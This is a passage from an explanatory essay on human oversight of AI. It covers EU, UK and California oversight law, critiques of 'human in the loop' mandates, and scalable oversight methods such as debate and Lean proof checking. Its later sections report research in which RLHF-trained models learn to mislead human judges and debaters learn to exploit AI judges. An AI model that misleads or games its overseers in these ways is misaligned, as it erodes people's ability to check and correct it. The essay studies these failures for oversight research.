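The argument is therefore strongest when a reviewer has no independent knowledge of the case and the worst errors are omissions. Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have measured how it performs on particular policing tasks. For summaries, a force could have officers read a sample of full transcripts and count what the AI left out. Until then, there is a good case for pausing summaries that go straight to someone who wasn't at the interview, and a weaker one for pausing drafts that the interviewing officer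 checks while her memory is fresh.

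## Legal duties to keep a human involved, and who is blamed

A pause on AI-written summaries would be a policy choice, but many organisations also have a legal duty to involve a person. Such duties have up to three aims:

- Accuracy: the person catches the system's mistakes.
- Contestability: someone affected by a decision can put his case and get the decision changed.
- Responsibility: an identifiable person or organisation answers for the result.

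A law can achieve one of these without the others.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The duties in Article 14 cover high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's credit. EU lawmakers postponed these duties in 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed sensitive purposes, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026) links the delay to technical standards that were not yet in place.

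The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which has five paragraphs:

1. Developers must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use.
2. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that developers could reasonably foresee.
3. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider, which develops the system, can build them in, specify measures for the deployer, which uses it, or do both.
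4. The provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:
   - (a) understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
   - (b) remain aware of automation bias
   - (c) interpret the output correctly
   - (d) decide not to use the system, or override its output
   - (e) stop it safely
5. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces on a street camera to a watchlist, the deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the check disproportionate.

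Article 14 is mainly meant to prevent harmful mistakes. It doesn't give a rejected job applicant a right to be heard, although Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of some decisions. Article 26 separately requires deployers to choose overseers with suitable skills.

The article covers some of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight better than others. Overseers get causal power from the right to override or stop the system, and epistemic access from being able to understand it. But the article has no rule on how long an overseer should have for each case or whether her employer may reward her for approving quickly.

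The two-person check also works less well if both people make the same mistakes. Suppose each officer wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, they will both confirm only one in 25. But a face-matching system tends to confuse people who look alike, and the same resemblance may fool both officers.

### Who has to counter automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They believe Article 14 is the first rule in EU law to name one, and they found no explanation in its legislative history for why lawmakers chose this one.

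They object that the Act gives the duty to the wrong party, or to only one of the parties that should have it. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer, which decides who checks the system's output and under what conditions. A provider can display a warning, but it can't stop a bank from giving each loan officer 400 files a day.

Awareness is also a modest goal, since planted errors misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. A provider could meet the duty without reducing the number of wrong outputs people accept.

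Enforcement is difficult too. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, a regulator would need to know what an unbiased person would have decided, and for many decisions, such as hiring, there may be no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias and to hold both providers and deployers accountable. They also ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself as a risk. The law could do this by making deployers plant known errors and report how many their reviewers catch. Regulators then wouldn't have to prove what a reviewer was thinking.

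### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the law's examples is the automatic refusal of an online loan application, like the baker's.

Article 22 has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 22 is therefore mainly about letting people contest decisions, and it doesn't require the human to be more accurate than the machine.

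In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and sends the score to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for details, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA itself, made the actual decisions.

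The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the court relied on two arguments. First, according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Second, counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring and the bank couldn't, since it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

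A lender can't avoid this ruling just by having an employee sign the refusal. One oddity of the test is that a careful loan officer who investigated every case might also follow an extremely accurate score almost every time, so a high rate of agreement can't distinguish her from someone who accepts every score without checking it. This matters less for contestability, because in both cases the applicant needs to know how the score was produced to challenge the refusal properly.

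The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also let companies treat automation as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made the same decision. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped the change to Article 22. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* notes that they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

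### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so a token signature doesn't exempt it from the rules. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify.

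The Act also lets organisations automate more decisions, because they no longer need one of the three EU exceptions unless the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health records. As in the EU, the safeguards required in return are mainly meant to let people challenge decisions. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

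Under both laws, adding a human reviewer can take rights away. If a loan officer seriously reconsiders the baker's file, the refusal is no longer solely automated, and he loses the right to contest it under these provisions. This would be reasonable if her review always included hearing from him, but she could study the file carefully without calling him. Wilson and colleagues suspect that most AI systems in use involve a person somewhere and so fall outside the GDPR's protection. After SCHUFA, though, involving a person only at the last step may not be enough to put a decision outside that protection.

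### California's law on AI-only dismissals

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the act covers only discipline and dismissal, while the bill he vetoed in 2025 would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring.

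According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer can't rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't do so, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use the output. An employee who is disciplined or dismissed this way must receive a written notice that says so and names a human contact. The employee can also ask for a description of the personal data that the system used.

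This is mainly a rule about accuracy. The employee gets information that could help him challenge the decision elsewhere, but the law doesn't give him a hearing or an internal appeal.

How much the review improves accuracy will depend on which records the reviewer checks. In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, a system flags an employee as chronically absent, but his file shows that he was on protected leave. A reviewer who reads the file will catch the mistake. But the law also lets her corroborate the decision with the data the system used. If she checks only the timecards, she will confirm that he was absent and miss the mistake.

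The law does not define "primarily", which National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* predicts will lead to litigation. Employers have a reason to argue that they relied on a system only a little. But once someone shows that an employer used a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer that keeps no record of its reviews may find this difficult. However, the penalty is only $500 per violation, and CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages.

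A second California law, AB 1979, is more concerned with responsibility. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that the law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. That professional can lose her licence, so patients know who has to answer for the decision.

### Green's argument against oversight mandates

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that they may do more harm than good. His argument runs roughly as follows:

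1. Oversight policies let governments use risky algorithms on condition that people oversee them.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't do what these policies require.
3. The condition therefore does little to reduce the risk.
4. It does make the algorithm seem safe, and it lets agencies and vendors avoid blame for the harm.
5. Therefore, oversight policies help governments to adopt algorithms that they shouldn't use.

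Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting the algorithm. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Suppose a benefits agency wants to use a fraud detector. Under an ordinary mandate, the agency can promise that caseworkers will check every case the detector flags. Green's proposal would require it to test first whether caseworkers can tell which cases were flagged wrongly. If they can't, the agency would need another safeguard or have to do without the detector.

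### What regulators assume about overseers

The EU's own data protection supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts much of Green's second premise. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes several assumptions about human oversight as wrong, including these:

- The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected. In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal.
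- The system will hand unusual cases to a person. Many systems can't recognise when a case is beyond them.
- Automation doesn't influence human judgement, which experiments on automation bias contradict.
- A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it. Police in Durham, England, used a program called HART to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say but often followed the rating.
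- Overseers have the authority to disagree. When an algorithm lowered about 40 percent of English pupils' predicted exam grades in 2020, the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how it was used.
- People and machines work better together. Boeing expected pilots to cope when the 737 MAX's automated flight control went wrong, but they lacked the information and training to do so, and two planes crashed.

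Some of these examples are weaker than others. Officers who often followed HART may have agreed with it for good reasons. The exam case shows what happens when overseers have no power, but it is little evidence of how well they would have used it. Still, the EDPS draws the useful practical conclusion that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding by itself.

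### An experiment with discriminatory recommendations

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people prevent an AI from discriminating. In the experiment, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair.

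The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI were less biased by gender, although the professionals' own prejudices still affected those decisions. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the AI.

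The experiment supports Green, but it gave people a task they are badly placed to do. If an AI recommends a man over a similarly qualified woman, the recommendation may look reasonable. The discrimination becomes obvious only when somebody compares hundreds of recommendations, which an auditor with the full records could do but a recruiter with two CVs can't. The experiment is therefore better evidence against relying on case-by-case review to prevent discrimination than against human oversight in general. It also suggests that a company would do more good by fixing the AI than by adding a reviewer.

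### Replies to Green

One reply is that Green's evidence concerns accuracy, while many mandates have another purpose. *The Right to Contest AI* (Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, 2021) defends a right for individuals to challenge AI decisions. The loan officer who hears the baker's appeal has to listen when he tells her about the hotel contract, and be able to act on it. She doesn't need to be better than the system at predicting defaults in general. This is a good defence of appeals, but it doesn't help people who never appeal or justify having somebody silently approve every output.

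Others appeal to dignity. Meg Leta Jones, in *The Right to a Human in the Loop* (2017), traces European rules such as Article 22 to the idea that it is degrading for a machine alone to judge a person. On that view, a human decision could be worth having even if it were no more accurate than the machine's. But a person who felt degraded by the machine would probably not be satisfied if someone approved its decision without reading the file.

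Defenders can also argue that governments will use algorithms with or without a mandate, and that weak review is better than none. Their best example is Michigan's wrongful fraud accusations, where findings reviewed by a person were wrong far less often than fully automated ones. Green could answer that his proposal would have required the state to test the system before using it, and that the state might then never have accused these people. The defenders' argument is stronger against repealing mandates than against replacing them with something stricter.

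Finally, the law could require better oversight. The EDPS accepts that adding a person doesn't by itself improve decisions, but still regards well-designed oversight as a safeguard. Article 14 already requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, and technical standards could make providers prove that their systems meet this requirement. This would meet half of Green's demand, because organisations would need evidence that their reviewers catch mistakes, but it wouldn't give the public a say in whether to use the system.

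Green's proposal has drawbacks too. Public approval takes time, and an agency that can't adopt an algorithm will continue with its existing procedure, which may be worse. The proposal also covers only governments, so it wouldn't protect the baker from his bank.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

Reporting by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum in 2023 shows how little a required review can involve. The US health insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to check whether a patient's tests and procedures were ones the company considered acceptable for the diagnosis. If they weren't, a company doctor could sign the refusal without opening the patient's file, and doctors signed refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 payment requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

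Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PXDX speeds up payment for routine, inexpensive procedures, that it uses simple matching rather than AI, and that most claims it reviews are paid automatically. It also said the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care.

Patients could still be left with the bill, and a doctor who doesn't open the file can't notice a mistake, whether it came from simple matching or AI. But the 1.2 seconds don't show that the refusals were wrong. If the matching rules were correct and the codes accurate, reading the files might have changed few decisions. The doctors' signatures would then have added nothing to accuracy, and Cigna could have defended the rules openly instead of presenting the refusals as medical judgements.

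Wilson and colleagues call the misleading use of phrases like "human in the loop" humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. They recommend asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. They also object to the loop metaphor. It fits a remotely controlled robot, whose operator receives information from the sensors and sends instructions back. But someone who approves a loan refusal doesn't have to send anything back to the machine, so the phrase may imply more control than that person has.

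Their paper identifies a legal incentive for companies to mislead people in this way, though it doesn't measure how often they do. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. A company could therefore have avoided the directive's rules by adding a person to the process, even if that person did nothing useful.

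### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a failure they had little control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

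One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it was closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Early accounts blamed the operators for misreading the situation, though the information they had was misleading.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

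Vasquez and Uber were both partly to blame. US accident investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone and would probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to prevent automation complacency. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, which left Vasquez alone to monitor a system that seldom required her to intervene, a task people are known to do badly.

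We can judge whether somebody is a moral crumple zone by comparing the blame she receives with what she could have done. A Cigna doctor who could have opened every file but chose not to deserves more blame than one whose targets left her no time. Investigators can tell the two apart only if they know how many cases each reviewer had, what she could see and what happened when she disagreed.

The AI Act, the GDPR and the California law mostly avoid this problem by placing their duties on organisations. For example, if a dismissal breaks the California law, SB 947, the employer pays the penalty even if a careless reviewer approved the dismissal. But SB 947 doesn't stop the employer from then disciplining the reviewer, however little time it gave her for the review.

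## Judging work that the judge could not have done

It is only fair to blame a reviewer for missing an error if she could have found it. That gets less likely as AI systems take on work that their reviewers couldn't do themselves. People who think oversight can still work often rely on the idea that checking is easier than doing. Set out in steps, their reasoning is:

1. For many tasks, a person can tell whether an answer is right even if she could not have found it.
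2. She can therefore accept a system's right answers and reject its wrong ones, and developers can train the system on her verdicts.
3. None of this requires her to be as capable as the system.
4. Therefore, people can oversee systems that are more capable than they are.

Most of the argument depends on the first step, which is true of some tasks and not others.

Factoring is the ideal case. Discovering that 8,051 is 83 times 97 takes a while, but confirming it takes only one multiplication. No computer in use today can factor a suitably chosen 600-digit number, but a laptop given the factors can multiply them instantly. The person checking doesn't have to trust whoever found the factors.

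Code with tests is harder to judge. Running the tests takes seconds, but they cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. The tests may also be wrong, as OpenAI found when it audited programming benchmarks. For example, a program that sorts a list of customers might also delete anyone who shares a name with another customer, and it would still pass every test in which all the names differ. However many tests a program passes, it may still have a bug like this one, which only a list with a repeated name would reveal.

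One wrong step can invalidate a long proof, so readers have to check every step. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a proof with 1,000 steps has only a 37 percent chance of containing no mistakes. There may also be few people who can follow the steps. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it acknowledged that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

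Policy advice may be no easier to check than to give. Suppose a system advises a government to raise the school starting age and predicts better exam results at 16. A minister can check the citations and the sums. But the exam results will arrive a decade later, after many other changes, and nobody will see what would have happened under the old rule. To judge the advice now, she needs much of the knowledge needed to produce it. If developers train the system on her immediate verdict, they reward advice that sounds right.

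### Critique, decomposition and debate

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge work that they could not do or fully check unaided. Three of these methods try to replace a hard check with easier ones. Suppose an AI system has written a 200-page report concluding that a bridge is safe, and an engineer has one day to review it.

With critique, a second AI system, or another copy of the same one, looks for flaws:

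1. The critic reads the report and lists possible mistakes, each with a page number and a reason.
2. The engineer checks those passages.
3. She rejects the report or sends it back if a serious objection holds up.

A critic helps because it is easier to show that a program is broken than to confirm that it works. Likewise, if a critic points out that page 140 of a report specifies the wrong grade of steel, the judge can look it up. But if the critic finds nothing, the judge can't tell whether the report is sound or the critic missed something.

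With decomposition, she splits the question instead:

1. She divides "Is the bridge safe?" into smaller questions, such as whether each cable can carry its load.
2. People or AI systems answer these, and split any that are still too hard.
3. She combines the answers into a verdict on the whole bridge.

Even if each part of a task is easy to check, the way the task was split can be wrong. For example, every cable in a bridge could be strong enough, but the bridge could still fail in a high wind because nobody checked how the whole structure would sway.

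Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. It works like this:

1. Two equally capable AI systems take opposite sides. One argues that the bridge is safe and the other that it isn't.
2. They take turns to make arguments and attack each other's. The second might claim that the load calculation for cable 12 is wrong.
3. If the first defends the calculation, the dispute narrows to something small, such as one number in a supplier's data sheet.
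4. The engineer decides which side has the better argument.
5. If the developer is using debate for training, the winner gets a reward.

The judge never has to check the other 199 pages, because each debater has a reason to find the worst flaw in the other's case. This works only if defending a lie is harder than exposing one. It may fail when an argument is so tangled that an honest opponent knows it is wrong but can't find the bad step. It may also fail if both debaters overlook the same flaw, or if neither of the two answers is right.

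When a developer asks people to rate answers directly, their opinions are the source of the labels. In a debate, the person is instead an arbiter who rules on the facts and objections that the systems supply. But if the developer rewards the winning system, her verdict also becomes a reference label, as the bank's old appeal decisions did.

### Early experiments on debate

Many early experiments used questions about a long text that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Researchers often compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single advocate argues for an answer that is right half the time.

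In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues found that human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate between language models, compared with 60 percent when they answered without help. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. But when judges heard only a single advocate, called a consultant, they agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe in *Confirmation bias*.

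This is good evidence for debate, but the setting suited debate. The debaters could quote the hidden text, and a program verified the quotations, so the judges received reliable facts that they had no other way to get.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, with weaker AI models in place of human judges. When the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge, judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when answering alone. Debate could make the judge less accurate if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Much of the earlier gain may therefore have come from giving judges missing facts rather than from helping them evaluate arguments.

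### Human judges in 2025 and 2026

Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people difficult questions on which GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time. The participants knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. All of them could chat with it, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides made people more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall. In the override formula, it seems to have raised *c*, but either by too little to matter or while also increasing false overrides.

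In the second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online, some with guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. This is discouraging because we would want a careful reviewer to look things up.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment with a more encouraging result, in which people chatting with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people who continued the conversation past the first turn were less likely to be right. People may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. They would then do better with the model even if nobody spotted a bad argument, but the benefit would shrink as models learned what people know. People may also have had longer conversations about harder questions, which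 could explain the lower accuracy.

Debate looked better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Human judges with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19 reached 70.1 percent accuracy, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 percent.

A larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used newer debaters and gave them no hidden text. It included five experiments with 507 people, using questions about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude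 Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge, single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group vote weighted by confidence, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the judges started so far below 50 percent that guessing at random after the debate would have raised their score by almost 9 points. With roughly 100 people in each experiment, the difference between the final scores of 57.6 and 48.8 percent could also be due to chance. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 75 percent of the time, but only about a quarter of judgements were that confident. Letting groups discuss the debate before answering again did not improve accuracy further.

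The judges also did much worse than five commercial AI models, which answered the same questions without debate and were right about 85 to 93 percent of the time. Anyone who could trust such a model to answer honestly would do better to ask it directly. Debate is for cases where people can't trust the model, so its results need to be compared with what a dishonest model could get them to believe.

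Carro and colleagues tested debate with AI judges, which developers might prefer to human judges because they cost less and already have more knowledge. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, so a weak AI judge can evidently abandon a correct answer after reading an argument.

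Debate may not keep up with better systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a study by Joshua Engels and colleagues that tested oversight methods in four games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but every method, including debate, succeeded less often as the system grew stronger.

### Can the judge be talked into a wrong answer?

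The main objection to these methods is that a system can win a judge's approval by being convincing rather than right. Training on people's approval can make this worse.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models with feedback that rewarded answers people would find convincing, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training made people more likely to approve the models' answers but did not make the answers more accurate. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 points on programming tasks. They might have judged better with more time and care, but many real reviewers also have only a few minutes.

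Newer systems are more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win bonuses. The debaters moved their conversation partners' views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. After about eight hours of coaching with the same AI, 43 of the debaters returned and were still less persuasive than it was.

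The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. Listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones. Whether they felt a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

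These conversations were mostly about what governments should do. Such questions often have no agreed right answer, so changing someone's mind was not the same as misleading her. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This fading does little to protect oversight, because a reviewer often has to decide the same day.

Defenders of debate can reply that Hackenburg and colleagues' listeners heard only one side. If an equally persuasive opponent attacks every false claim, the two advocates' persuasiveness may cancel out. Khan and colleagues' results support this, since stronger advocates misled judges when arguing alone but helped them when arguing against each other.

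However, cancelling out persuasion doesn't by itself lead to the truth. Suppose a judge thinks two answers are equally likely, and each advocate can multiply the odds of his own answer by four. If she hears only the advocate for the wrong answer, she will give the right one a probability of 20 percent. If she hears both, she returns to 50 percent, which is safer but no better than guessing. She can do better only if the honest advocate has an advantage. If he can multiply the odds by six because some of his points are hard to rebut, she gets to 60 percent, close to what Carro and colleagues' judges achieved.

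The size of this edge depends on the rules of the debate as well as the question. A word limit prevents either side from overwhelming the judge with claims, and confirmed quotations let her settle some disputes by reading a sentence. A consistent bias in the judge is harder to deal with. If she tends to believe the more familiar answer, debaters trained on her verdicts can learn to make false answers sound familiar. Researchers call this judge hacking. Carro and colleagues cite one training experiment in which debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit an AI judge. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which debate training reduced such exploitation compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

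### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians can check some of their work without relying on persuasion. In the formal language Lean, each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the proof passes without placeholders or extra assumptions, the formal statement follows from Lean's basic axioms, however long the proof is. This takes decomposition as far as it will go, by making every step small enough for a machine to check. It makes a long proof more like factoring, because nobody has to trust the author.

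OpenAI has relied heavily on Lean. On 8 September 2026, the company announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had solved a famous problem about whether smooth fluid motion can break down. It published a written proof and a Lean version. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

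Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof, so people must still read the others. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones, and that the company revised 14 others. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI's own audit or outside experts found the error. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some proofs that lack a Lean version. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, which would help readers judge how reliable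 the published results are.

### What mathematicians still have to judge

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 is 0. If a problem is translated carelessly, Lean could therefore accept a proof that *a* − *b* is never negative. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that ten earlier results from OpenAI, all with Lean proofs, still needed a mathematician to check for such errors.

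Even a faithful statement may not answer the question people care about. The official Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, A to D, and requires a proof of any one. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Says Internal AI System Solved Longstanding Navier-Stokes Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, which allow an outside force to act on the fluid, while A and B do not. A proof of C or D would meet the terms of the problem, but it would not show whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

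A Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they had deliberately factored the expression incorrectly in their proof, as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and returned a valid Lean proof, so anyone who took it as confirmation of the written proof would have been wrong.

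Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean version in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. At one point the paper claims an estimate that requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version requires five and so proves something weaker. At another, the two use different arguments for different bounds. Bastounis and colleagues say the written proof needs the same peer review as any other, but they don't claim it is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

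The episode is also an example of critique. Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that they were worried about one part of the paper and asked it to look for discrepancies. In under four minutes it found the discrepancy about derivatives and quoted both passages with their locations. A reader can compare the passages without redoing the search, though checking the details still requires a mathematician.

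People also have to judge whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers that the list's maintainer, Thomas Bloom, didn't know about. Lean proofs of the results would not have revealed the mistake, because Lean doesn't check whether a theorem has been proved before. Credit raises a similar problem. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results in an OpenAI paper from the summer of 2026 used ideas from recent work without citing it properly.

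People also decide which results deserve attention, and this is slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Other mathematicians found some of the writing almost impossible to follow. A correct proof that nobody understands still establishes its theorem, but gives mathematicians little to use on the next problem.

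Such judgements can take years, and the rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize for solving the Navier–Stokes problem allow for this. According to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*, the institute will consider a solution only after it has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

In late October, OpenAI announced another result, on the mathematical foundations of a theory in particle physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Hindustan Times quotes the committee as wanting to be "convinced that it is correct" before releasing the proof. Until then, other mathematicians can't read the argument or check it by running a Lean file.

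## Which roles remain for people as systems become more capable

Mathematicians still have to judge whether a Lean proof answers the question they care about, but better AI systems may take over some of that work too. To see which human roles depend on being more accurate than the machine, we can imagine a system that, given the same information, is right more often than any person on every kind of question with a checkable answer. It reads scans better than any radiologist and predicts defaults better than any loan officer, though it still makes some mistakes.

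Nobody has built such a system, and its accuracy would still leave many questions unsettled. Some questions have no checkable answer, such as how many borrowers who would have repaid a bank should turn away to avoid one default. A system can also be right about nearly everything and still do things its owners don't want.

| What people do | What the role rests on | In the thought experiment |
|---|---|---|
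| Catch errors | Being more accurate on some recognisable cases | Disappears |
| Supply local facts | Access to facts that the system lacks | Weakens |
| State preferences and consent | The person's own standing | Remains |
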